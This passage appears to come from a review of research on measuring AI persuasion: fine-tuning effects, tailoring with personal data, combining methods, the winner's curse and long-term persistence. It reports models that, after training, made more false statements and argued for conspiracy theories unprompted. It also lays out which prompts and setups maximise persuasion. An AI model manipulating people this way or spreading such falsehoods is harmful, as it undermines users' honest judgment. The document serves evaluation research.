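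The trained models also made more false or inflammatory statements in most comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. Some of the reported increases are large only in relative terms. The share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

Training can also increase how often a model tries to persuade. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same Anthropic dataset that Dalmiere and colleagues used, after removing 280 deceptive arguments and leaving about a thousand on harmless topics. They then ran the Attempt to Persuade Eval without instructing the model to persuade. When simulated users said they doubted a conspiracy theory, the model argued for the theory in 59% of cases, up from 23% before training. For acts that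 almost everyone considers harmful, the rate rose from 0% to 4%.

The format of the training data may explain part of this. Every example answered a bare claim with an argument, so the model may have learned to argue for whatever claim a user mentions. Training a comparison model on balanced answers to the same claims would have tested this, but Chang and colleagues didn't do so. They counted attempts to persuade, so the study does not show whether the model would have convinced anyone.

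The result still matters for measuring an elicitation gap. An evaluator might fine-tune a model for persuasion and then, to save effort, measure default behaviour on the same model by leaving out the instruction to persuade. If the training taught the model to argue unprompted, that baseline will be too high and the measured gap too small. The evaluator needs to measure default behaviour on the version the developer shipped.

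## Tailoring arguments with personal data

Before the 2016 US presidential election, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data on 50 million voters to aim political adverts at particular people. Since then, many people have worried that a persuader who knows enough about each voter could pick the argument most likely to work on them. This takes less work with language models, because nobody has to write a separate message for each person. But researchers disagree about how much personalisation adds. Some studies report large gains, while the largest study found a gain of less than half a point.

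### Three methods with small gains

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their systems personal data in three ways.

1. In the first experiment, they added two things to the model's instructions: the participant's initial rating of the stance and the reasons they had written for it.
2. In the second, they fine-tuned models on a mixture of conversations. About half came with the person's rating, reasons and nine further facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their view, and how important they found the issue.
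3. In the second and third, they trained the reward model, which scores candidate replies, on a similar mixture. They then randomised whether it saw these details when choosing replies.

Tailoring arguments with personal data increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no tailoring method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average configuration in the study moved people by 9.4 points, so tailoring increased persuasion by roughly 5%. Using the information prompt instead of the plain prompt added about five times as many points as tailoring did.

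This is the best available estimate because both sides of the comparison were AI conversations, and the interval is narrow enough to make an average gain of a full point very unlikely. The estimate still depends on how well the systems used the data. Fine-tuning had added little even without personal details, so a better method might produce a larger gain from the same data.

### The 81% figure

The best-known evidence for a large gain is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of 900 Americans. Each participant spent about ten minutes debating a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned the sides at random, and the opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants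 rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

| Opponent | Had personal data | Odds of higher agreement with the opponent, compared with a human who had no data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% (95% interval 26.0 to 160.7) |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% (−16.2 to 77.3) |
| Human | Yes | −15.7% (−42.2 to 23.0) |

The 81.2% compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it mixes the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. The two can be separated by dividing the odds:

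$$\underbrace{1.812}_{\text{both changes}} = \underbrace{1.219}_{\text{human to GPT-4}} \times \underbrace{1.487}_{\text{adding the data}}.$$

Giving GPT-4 the data therefore raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. The original article reported this difference as significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error in *Author Correction*, which changed the p-value to 0.07. They now urge caution in attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalisation. In October 2026, Dalmiere and colleagues still misread the 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and called personalisation decisive on that basis.

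Odds are also easy to mistake for the size of a change in opinion. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues estimated that people who faced GPT-4 with personal data moved 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than people who faced a human without it, which is 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. On a logarithmic scale, the data accounts for about two-thirds of the 81.2% increase in odds, which would be roughly 6 of those 9 points. By the same rough conversion, the 0.43 points in Hackenburg's study would correspond to an increase in odds of about 3%. That is inside Salvi's interval, so the debates are compatible with a gain as small as Hackenburg's, but also with a much larger one.

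Even comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data doesn't completely isolate the effect of the data. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the six facts, they also told it to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more persuasive, and that instruction might have helped by itself. Because participants had to argue a side, they also tended to become more convinced of it, except when they debated the GPT-4 that had their personal data. Part of the measured effect may be that GPT-4 stopped people from persuading themselves, which is different from changing the mind of someone who is only asked for their opinion.

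### Matched, mismatched and untargeted messages

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven experiments with a total of 1,788 people and concluded that tailoring makes messages more persuasive. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts for opposite personalities, such as one for enthusiastic extraverts and one for reserved, quiet people. Participants said which advert in each pair they found more effective, then took a personality test. More extraverted people tended to favour the extraverted advert, and there were similar patterns for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 471 people instead of 120, the same three patterns appeared but were weaker.

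These results show that people prefer an advert written for someone like them to one written for their opposite. Participants never saw a good advert written for everyone, so we can't tell whether the matching advert would do better than that. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* has the same limitation. It tested real political adverts from Facebook and found that people rated an advert as more persuasive the better it matched their own openness to experience. In both cases people rated the adverts, and they can prefer one advert to another without changing their beliefs.

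*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared three kinds of messages written by GPT-4: some tailored to the reader's true attributes, some tailored to false ones, and some written for no particular audience. The messages were 200 words long and covered four political issues.

| Message | Persuasive effect (points) |
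|---|---|
| Untargeted | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the reader's true attributes | 4.83 |
| Tailored to false attributes | 3.12 |

Correctly tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than untargeted ones. The difference was not significant (p = 0.23), but the p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8, so a gain of more than about a point is unlikely. If the study had compared correctly tailored messages only with incorrectly tailored ones, tailoring would have looked helpful. Giving GPT-4 more attributes, up to nine, made no significant difference either.

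Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments on these issues may appeal to most people. GPT-4 may misrepresent what particular groups believe. Or it may represent a group's average opinion accurately but reduce its members to a stereotype, which could put readers off. The last two are faults of the model, so a newer one might do better.

The researchers on the two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the advertising experiments, wrote to the journal to warn against treating the political result as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and said they expected other experiments to find advantages from tailoring. In the next large test of AI messages on American political issues, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025),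 neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

### Donations, adverts and heart rates

Newer experiments have moved beyond political opinions. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. Each charity had a short social media post written by a human or GPT-4.5. The post was generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone with different traits.

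In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts did not raise significantly more in donations than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the 10-cent bonus and generic posts 11.1%. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about a quarter of a cent. It is also weak evidence about AI in particular, because the estimate combines human and AI posts. The researchers reused the AI posts from the first experiment but recruited new human writers, who wrote tailored posts for people like themselves. Readers rated the AI's generic and tailored posts almost equally persuasive (4.94 and 4.93 out of 7). And because donations to all six charities came from the same bonus, tailoring could have redirected donations without increasing the total.

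*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared adverts written by AI with adverts written by human experts. When the AI and the experts both tailored adverts to openness or neuroticism, 400 participants chose the AI's version 51.1% of the time. When both used general principles such as authority or consensus, 800 participants chose the AI's version 59.1% of the time. Each percentage compares the AI with humans doing the same task, so the results don't show how much tailoring adds or whether AI persuades better with general appeals than with personal ones. The AI may have scored lower on tailored adverts just because the experts were better at writing those than general ones.

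*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a very small study, had 24 people talk with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes, in which the model argued against an opinion they held. In half of the conversations, the model received the measurements after each turn. Participants didn't learn about this until halfway through.

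With the measurements, participants moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). That is equivalent to 9.5 points out of 100 (about 1 to 18). Before they knew about the sensing, participants also rated the model 1.42 points more persuasive when the sensing was on.

However, whenever Wei and colleagues gave the model the measurements, they also told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. About 68% of its replies then contained a question, compared with 92% without the measurements. This more assertive style could have persuaded people even if the model learned nothing useful from their pupils. In a preliminary test, judges spotted emotional adaptation in 15% of cases when the model had only the instruction, and in nearly all cases when it had the measurements too. So the data changed what the model wrote, but the researchers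 didn't test whether accurate data persuaded people better than random numbers would have.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict between these results comes from differences in what the studies compared. The large estimates mostly come from comparing tailored messages with mismatched ones, or AI with people. When the persuader stayed the same and the alternative was untargeted, the more precise studies of political opinion found effects ranging from slightly negative to under 1 point. The debates and the headset study suggest larger gains, but their estimates are imprecise, and the model received extra instructions along with the personal data. Dalmiere and colleagues' tailored GPT-4 texts did no better than neutral sentences, but the study didn't test untailored persuasive texts, so it can't show whether tailoring made a difference.

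The benefit of personal data depends on whether it helps the model choose a better argument for that person, not only on the kind of data. Salvi's GPT-4 had only six demographic facts, while Hackenburg's systems had people's own reasons for their views and still gained little.

The formula for selecting replies can be adapted to show this. Suppose a model chooses one of $k$ arguments that are equally good on average. Let $s$ be the spread in how well an argument works on one person compared with its average, and $\rho$ the correlation between the model's guess about that and the truth. Then

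$$\text{gain from tailoring} \approx \rho \times s \times m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is again the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. If $s$ were 2 points (an invented figure) and the model had 12 arguments, perfect knowledge of the person would be worth about 3.3 points. A gain of 0.43 would mean that $\rho$ was only 0.13. But the same gain could come from a model that predicts well when people hardly differ in which arguments work on them. Better data would help a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

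Tailoring also has less to add when the generic approach is already strong. It matters most when the model has room for only one argument. In a long conversation, a model can present a dozen, and the one that suits the person will probably be among them. This might help explain why the estimated gains from tailoring are largest for Salvi's and Wei's models, which could write no more than two sentences at a time. However, the donation posts were just as short and tailoring them gained little, which counts against this explanation. An experiment that randomised both the length of replies and access to personal data would test it directly.

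Conversation may further reduce the value of a profile because people reveal their reasons as they talk. In Hackenburg's experiments, a model without any personal data could still respond to what the participant wrote. A profile would then mainly tell the model things it could otherwise learn within a turn or two. This can't be the whole explanation, because tailoring also didn't help in Hackenburg and Margetts's single messages, whose readers had no chance to reveal anything.

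### Untested data

An estimate of 0.43 points for what personalisation adds is reasonable for a group that can survey people before contacting them. It is much less reliable for a platform that has years of someone's private conversations, or a record of which appeals have worked on them before. No published test appears to have measured how much either kind of data adds to persuasion.

The closest test of chat history is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), which studied advice. In it, 992 people talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group the model remembered previous sessions, for another it had the results of a long survey about the person, and for a third it had no personal information. After the first session, both personalised groups reported being less willing to take the model's advice than the third group.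 The model had no earlier sessions to remember yet, so the memory group's reluctance probably came from the model's instructions on how to personalise. By the end, neither kind of personalisation had made people accept more of the model's bad suggestions in a separate task. The memory group accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions, but the paper did not correct that result for the number of outcomes tested. Five days is also a short history compared with a regular user's.

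The effects of tailoring might accumulate over many messages. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) found no detectable link between tailoring a single message to someone's personality and how they rated it. People who received tailored messages more often found the messages more personal, but the study's design can't distinguish an effect that builds up over time from lasting differences between people.

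In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's long posting history helps predict which comments will persuade them. They used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the comments that change their mind. They trained one model to find relevant items among a user's old posts and another to summarise them, then used a third to predict which comments had succeeded. For Llama-3.3-70B, the chance of ranking a successful comment above an unsuccessful one rose from 65% to 68%. For GPT-4o mini, it fell slightly, from 64% to 63%. Some of the improvement may come from recognising persuadable people, which doesn't help a persuader choose an argument.

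A record of past appeals could be more useful, but only if it is long. Suppose the difference in how well two styles of argument work on a person has a spread of 2 points across people, and each measured change of opinion has 15 points of noise, about the figure in Hackenburg's study. After ten conversations, five in each style, the correlation between the estimated and true difference would be only about 0.2. After 1,000 conversations, it would be about 0.9. A survey researcher could collect the shorter record, but only a platform or a widely used AI system could collect the longer one. Even they would have to infer changes of opinion from what users write and do, which adds more noise.

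To isolate the value of chat history, an evaluator could recruit people willing to share theirs and randomly assign each to one of three versions of the same model:

- one with the person's own history
- one with a stranger's history, presented as the person's own
- one with no history

A test of tailoring would compare three versions of the model, given the person's own profile, someone else's profile, or no profile. All three would have the same issues, length limits and instruction to adapt to the person. The 'own profile' version's advantage over the 'no profile' version is the gain from the data. Comparing it with the 'someone else's profile' version shows whether the model uses what is specific to the person. That version can't replace the one with no profile as a baseline, because a mismatched profile can make a model less persuasive than no profile. An 80% chance of detecting a 1-point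 gain would require about 3,700 people in each group.

To test whether a record of past appeals to a person makes a model more persuasive, an evaluator would first need to collect that record. They would assign styles of argument at random over many conversations with the same people and measure their opinions each time. They would then randomise whether the model chooses its next argument using that person's own record or the average record of everyone else. The average is needed as a comparison because a model that has learned which arguments work on most people would become more persuasive without knowing anything about the individual.

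## Combining methods and estimating the maximum

A well-resourced actor could use all of these methods at once. The obvious way to forecast the result is to add up the separate gains. In Hackenburg's study, the plain prompt moved people by 8.34 points, the information prompt added 2.26, reply selection added 0.63 on commercial models and personal data added 0.43:

$$8.34 + 2.26 + 0.63 + 0.43 = 11.66.$$

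But Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive conditions they tested had an effect of 15.9 points. The sum is more than a quarter lower than this estimate.

### Where the other four points come from

Most of the gap comes from the choice of model. The four numbers in the sum are averages over different experiments and models. The 8.34 includes several small open models, the weakest of which moved people by 1.24 points. The third experiment used four commercial models, and its results give a more realistic sum. The figures below are rough calculations from the published averages.

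| Configuration | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, all experiments | 8.3 |
| Plain prompt, third experiment | 10.7 |
| Information prompt, third experiment | 13.5 |
| Information prompt, two most persuasive models only | 15.4 |
| The same, with reply selection and personal data for everyone | 16.2 |

The last step is small partly because, in the third experiment, the reward model already chose the replies for half of the people, and half had a system that used their personal data. Extending both methods to everyone therefore adds only half of each gain. The total of 16.2 is close to the 15.9 that Hackenburg and colleagues reported, so adding the gains works reasonably well here if the sum starts from the right model and uses the prompt's effect on that model.

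That response varied a lot. Two choices **interact** when the effect of one depends on the other. For methods A and B, the interaction is

$$I = E(\text{both}) - E(\text{A only}) - E(\text{B only}) + E(\text{neither}),$$

and simple addition is correct only when $I$ is zero. In the third experiment, the information prompt helped the two most persuasive models most.

| Model | Other seven prompts (points) | Information prompt (points) | Difference |
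|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 10.49 | 15.51 | 5.02 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.84 | 15.37 | 3.53 |
| Grok-3 | 9.00 | 11.81 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.52 | 10.37 | 1.85 |

GPT-4.5 gained 3.15 points more from the prompt than the older GPT-4o (95% interval 1.35 to 4.94). The newer GPT-4o gained 1.71 points more than the older one (−0.04 to 3.47). The article describes both differences as significant, but the second narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.056). In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 again gained more than the older GPT-4o, by 2.53 points, but this estimate comes from far fewer people and has a very wide interval.

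The number of claims can't fully explain the pattern. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made 22 more claims per conversation than with the other prompts, the largest increase of the four models, but its persuasiveness increased less than that of GPT-4.5, which made 14 more claims.

The other combinations show no clear interactions. Fine-tuning and reply selection together did about as well as expected from their separate gains (a difference of −0.26 points, −1.11 to 0.60). On open models in the second experiment, personal data added 0.89 points with reply selection and 0.25 without any persuasion training or selection. In the third experiment, it added less with selection (0.35 points) than without training or selection (0.77). Both differences could be due to chance.

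Tuning one method at a time is risky because methods can interact. In the first conversations of the first experiment, which used mostly open models, the debate prompt beat the plain prompt by 1.97 points and the information prompt beat the plain prompt by 1.41. An evaluator might have chosen the debate prompt from these results and used it on the commercial models of the third experiment. There, the debate prompt added 1.16 points and the information prompt added 2.81, so the evaluator would have lost 1.65 points. The first ranking may well have been due to chance, and the issues also differed between the experiments, but an evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing the prompts again on the model being evaluated.

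### How the researchers arrived at 15.9

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the maximum from data they already had, in four steps.

1. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict attitude change from the experiment, model, type of training, prompt and use of personal data.
2. They divided the data into parts, or folds, and predicted the results in each fold using a forest fitted only to the others.
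3. They picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They left out the first conversations of the first experiment, which covered a different set of issues.
4. They reported the effect they had actually observed in those 500 conversations.

The 15.9-point estimate compares with 9.4 points for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed with the stance, Hackenburg and colleagues reported 26.5 points in their preprint, against an average of 15.2. The later version gives 26.1 but still describes it as 74.3% above 15.2, which fits only the older figure. The 500 conversations contained an average of 22.5 fact-checkable claims each. GPT-4.5 with the information prompt averaged 22.3 in the third experiment, so many of the 500 conversations probably came from that combination.

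This procedure, called cross-fitting, ensures that no conversation gets into the 500 because of its own result. Simply picking the condition with the highest average effect and reporting that average would have favoured conditions that happened to get persuadable people. The third experiment alone had 128 combinations of model, prompt, reply selection and personal data, most with about 170 people each. If all of them had been equally persuasive, the highest estimate would still have been about 3 points too high.

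Even with cross-fitting, the 15.9-point estimate may average over several systems, because different folds can favour different conditions. No single system was chosen and then tested on new people. Hackenburg and colleagues give no interval for the estimate, but judging by the standard errors of similar groups in the study, the interval would be about 1.6 points either way. The estimate is therefore statistically indistinguishable from the 15.5 points that GPT-4.5 reached with the information prompt, averaged over people with and without reply selection and personal data. Choosing the model and the prompt accounts for nearly all of the measured maximum.

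The method also can't find anything better than the conditions in the data. The researchers never fine-tuned the strongest models for persuasion, and no condition used an instruction outside the original set or chose among more than 20 replies. The later comparison with human experts provides a rough outside check. Newer models with the information prompt moved people by 13.9 points on ten other British issues. That is in the same range as the 15.9, but the models and issues were different, so it neither confirms nor contradicts that figure.

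### The winner's curse, worked through

Suppose an evaluator tests fifty configurations on about 100 people each, so that each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points. Let $\mu$ be the average true effect, $\tau$ the spread of true effects, $e$ the standard error and $m_{50} = 2.25$ the expected maximum of fifty standard normal draws. If the true effects and the errors are both roughly normal, then on average

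$$\text{highest estimate} = \mu + m_{50}\sqrt{\tau^2 + e^2},$$

$$\text{true effect of that configuration} = \mu + m_{50}\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + e^2}}.$$

With $\mu$ at 9 points, the results are as follows.

| | All fifty equally persuasive ($\tau = 0$) | True effects vary ($\tau = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate (points) | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| True effect of the configuration that got it (points) | 9.0 | 11.4 |
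| True effect of the best configuration (points) | 9.0 | 12.4 |

When all fifty configurations are equally persuasive, the one with the highest score still appears to improve persuasion by 3.4 points. When the true effects vary, the top scorer is 2.4 points better than average but appears 4.8 points better. It is also, on average, a point worse than the best configuration in the set, because a less persuasive configuration often scores higher than the best one by chance.

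*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the overestimate for the chosen option, here 2.4 points, from regret, the point lost by not choosing the best option. Correcting the estimate does not reduce regret. The paper finds that picking the option with the highest uncorrected estimate consistently minimises regret, and that the uncorrected estimate also becomes the most accurate as true effects differ more. An evaluator can therefore use uncorrected estimates to choose an option, as long as they don't report the uncorrected estimate as that option's effect.

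### Correcting the estimate

The simplest remedy is to retest the winner on new participants, as the definition of the elicited ceiling requires. Repeated retests would average 11.4 points, the winner's true effect. Based on the standard errors in Hackenburg's study, about 1,500 people talking to the system and 1,000 in a control group would give an interval of about one point either side of the estimate.

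An evaluator with a fixed number of participants has to take the confirmation sample from those available for the search. Halving the search to 50 people per configuration raises the standard error to 2.1 points and lowers the expected true effect of the winner from 11.4 to 10.9. That loss is modest, given that the evaluator can assign the other 2,500 people to the winner and a control group instead of dividing them among all fifty configurations.

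**Shrinkage** needs no new participants. It pulls each estimate towards the average:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + e^2}\,(\text{estimate} - \mu).$$

When $\tau$ and $e$ are both 1.5, the fraction is one half, and 13.8 becomes 11.4. When the true effects are all equal, the fraction is zero and every estimate becomes 9. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate $\tau$ from the same results by checking how much more they vary than they would by chance alone.

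Shrinkage can underestimate the maximum because it assumes that the winner belongs to the same bell curve as the rest. If forty-nine prompts are ordinary and one is a real breakthrough, shrinkage will attribute most of that prompt's advantage to luck. An evaluator can reduce the problem by shrinking towards the average for similar configurations, such as those using the same model, but should still retest a surprising winner.

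**Corrected confidence intervals** are wider than ordinary ones to account for the search. The crudest version covers all fifty configurations at once. For the winner, it would extend 4.9 points either way, compared with 2.9 for an ordinary 95% interval, so the evaluator could say only that the effect is probably between about 9 and 19 points.

The best-known refinement is *Inference on Winners*, by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey. As *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes it, their hybrid method uses a conditional interval when the signal is strong and an interval that covers every option when it is weak. The conditional interval accounts for the configuration having come top. The hybrid interval is correct 95% of the time over many searches, but not necessarily among the searches where a particular configuration wins.

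*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the hybrid method's intervals stay somewhat wider than ordinary ones even when the winner is obvious, and offers an alternative that adapts to how clear the win is. It also notes that methods that split the data or add random noise to the choice pick a slightly worse winner. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem with a randomised choice that is nearly as good as taking the top results, and its intervals are shorter than those of existing methods.

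These intervals are most useful for a finished study that can't be extended. An evaluator who can still recruit participants should usually run the confirmation test instead, because it gives a narrower interval and requires no assumptions about how the search worked. It can also expose mistakes that no statistical correction would catch, such as a software fault that gave one configuration longer conversations.

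### How many people a test needs

Each person's final attitude has about 15 points of noise, so detecting small gains requires large samples. The table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level, or at a stricter level that allows for fifty comparisons.

| Comparison | People per group, 3-point gain | People per group, 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|
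| One planned comparison of two configurations | 410 | 3,700 |
| One of fifty comparisons, corrected for the number | 890 | 8,000 |
| Interaction between two methods (four groups) | 820 | 7,400 |

Detecting a gain a third as large takes nine times as many participants. A modest study can detect a 3-point gain, but only a very large one can measure gains as small as those from personal data or from reply selection on commercial models.

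Measuring an interaction takes even more people, because it is a difference between two differences. Detecting a 1-point interaction takes nearly 30,000 people in total. The interval for fine-tuning combined with reply selection came from more than 19,000 people and is still consistent with the two methods interfering with each other by up to 1.1 points. So for most pairs of methods, nobody knows whether the combined gain is within a point of the sum of the separate gains.

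### Testing every combination or narrowing the field

Hackenburg's third experiment was a **full factorial**, meaning it tested every combination of its four factors. Every participant contributes to the estimate for every factor, so the same 7,400 people are enough to measure 1-point gains from both reply selection and personal data. The design can also reveal interactions, such as GPT-4.5's unusually large gain from the information prompt.

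However, this design is an inefficient way to find the maximum persuasive effect. One participant in eight got the information prompt, and about three in five of those talked to one of the two most persuasive models. Around 93% of the sample therefore went to combinations of model and prompt that were unlikely to be the most persuasive, including several hundred conversations in which Grok-3 or the older GPT-4o attempted deep canvassing.

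An **adaptive search** drops poor configurations as results come in. With the same fifty configurations and 5,000 people, the evaluator could try each configuration on 50 people, then try the best ten on another 250 people each. By a rough calculation, the configuration chosen this way has a true effect of about 11.8 points, compared with 11.4 when every configuration gets 100 people. Getting the same improvement without adapting would take about twice as many participants.

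Adaptive searches also have problems. The winner's estimate is still too high and needs confirmation. People recruited in the second round may differ from those in the first, or an issue may have been in the news between rounds, so each round needs its own control group. A configuration that starts badly by chance is not tested again. With 50 people per configuration, the standard error is 2.1 points, so the best of the fifty will sometimes not be among the last ten.

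An evaluator could combine the two designs by running a small factorial to learn which factors matter and whether they interact, searching adaptively among the promising combinations, and then confirming the result for one system on new people. The factorial stage is most useful when there are too many combinations to test individually, because the evaluator can use its results to predict a combination's effect from the effects of its parts. The accuracy of those predictions depends on whether the evaluator's assumption about interactions is right.

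Testing more varied configurations can raise the winner's expected true effect more than adding participants does. Going from fifty configurations to a hundred, with 100 people each, doubles the number of participants but raises that effect by only 0.3 points. Fifty configurations whose true effects varied twice as much, with the same average, would raise it from 11.4 to 15.0 points. Using different models, kinds of training and conversation formats might produce that much variation, though fifty rewordings of one instruction are unlikely to.

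### What political campaigns gain from searching

Political campaigns already run searches like this to choose their adverts. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through Swayable, a testing company, in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 video adverts on more than 500,000 people, who saw either a campaign advert or an unrelated public service announcement and then answered questions about the candidates. The researchers had every eligible experiment, so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results.

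| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Spread of true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the first spread from 1.5, the figure in the article's text, to 1.4. These figures exclude the variation expected from chance. However, the evidence that adverts differed at all was borderline in the 2020 races below presidential level (p = 0.054).

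On average, the standard deviation of the adverts' effects was about half the mean effect, so an advert one standard deviation above the mean was about 50% more persuasive than a typical one. Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns with media budgets from $500,000 to $5 million, assuming that each advert cost $15,000 to make and each test participant cost $2.50. The campaigns won the most votes when they spent about 10% to 13% of the budget on making and testing alternatives. Hewitt and colleagues scored each campaign by the true effect of the advert it chose, so these returns already allow for the winner's curse. They also assumed that differences between adverts shrink outside the survey in proportion to the average effect.

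The percentage gains from picking the best advert probably don't carry over to AI prompts. The effects of the eight prompts in Hackenburg's study had a spread of about 1.16 points around an average of nearly 9, or 13%. Picking the best of ten adverts that vary as much as these did would beat the average by about 77%, but picking the best of ten prompts that vary as much as Hackenburg's would beat it by only about 21%. The gain in points is still larger for prompts, because the average AI conversation has a much larger effect than one advert.

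The campaign data favour testing over relying on theory. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as an angry tone, new facts or an ordinary person as the speaker predicted which adverts worked. Across 39 sets of comparisons between elections, only one feature had a significant effect in the same direction each time. Adverts that raters considered pushier improved people's opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 elections, but this result didn't extend to vote choice. If AI persuasion is similar, it is reasonable to include last year's best prompt in this year's search, but reusing it without a new search would be a poor choice.

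The experiments also show why an adaptive search needs careful records. Swayable adjusted the probability of people seeing each advert during an experiment but did not save those probabilities. In eleven experiments it added or removed an advert partway through, and Hewitt and colleagues had to discard all the data collected after the change.

Searching for a persuasive AI configuration is cheap by a campaign's standards. At the pay rate assumed earlier for a funded group, the 5,000 conversations in the worked example would cost about £9,000, and writing new prompts would add almost nothing. In the simulations, even the smallest campaign did best when it spent at least $50,000 on its search. An evaluator who stops at 5,000 conversations may therefore search less than a Senate campaign would.

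## Whether the ceiling holds for actions, over time and outside the laboratory

A search for the most persuasive configuration finds the one that scores highest on whatever the evaluator measures. Most of the ceilings discussed so far, including the 15.9-point estimate, are based on people's stated opinions a few minutes after a conversation that researchers paid them to have. A real campaign usually wants votes or money, often weeks later, from people who have no reason to keep reading.

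### From opinions to actions

Conversations with AI can change what people do as well as what they say. In the petition study by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, people counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Talking with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than a control group (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and those who had talked with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more.

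The configurations that change opinions most are not reliably the ones that get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared each configuration's effect on support for a petition with its effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few configurations, the 95% intervals are roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

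The information prompt was among the best at changing opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight prompts. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. An evaluator who tuned the prompt on opinions and then measured signing could have reported a ceiling 7.5 points too low. Some of that gap is luck, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of eight estimates, but about 5 points would remain after shrinkage.

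The models changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but raised signing mostly among those who did. Facts may give doubters reasons to reconsider, while supporters who haven't signed may only need encouragement. An evaluator who recruits mainly opponents could therefore miss most of a model's ability to get supporters to sign.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues took this into account in their donation experiment. They told Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked well for petitions. They tested no other prompt, so 21.3 is the effect of one sensible configuration, and a search might find a better one. The stakes were also tiny, so the result is weak evidence of how easily a model could persuade someone to give away £100.

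### What is left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed a political issue rated it once more. The effect of AI on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up.

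Two earlier studies re-surveyed participants after a shorter interval. Hackenburg and colleagues studied people who had talked with GPT-4o. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied Americans who had discussed college tuition for undocumented immigrants with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Persuader and subject | Delay | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left |
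|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, British political issues | 1 month | — | — | 36% and 42%, in two rounds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, immigration | 5 weeks | 0.363 on a five-point scale | 0.206 | 57% |
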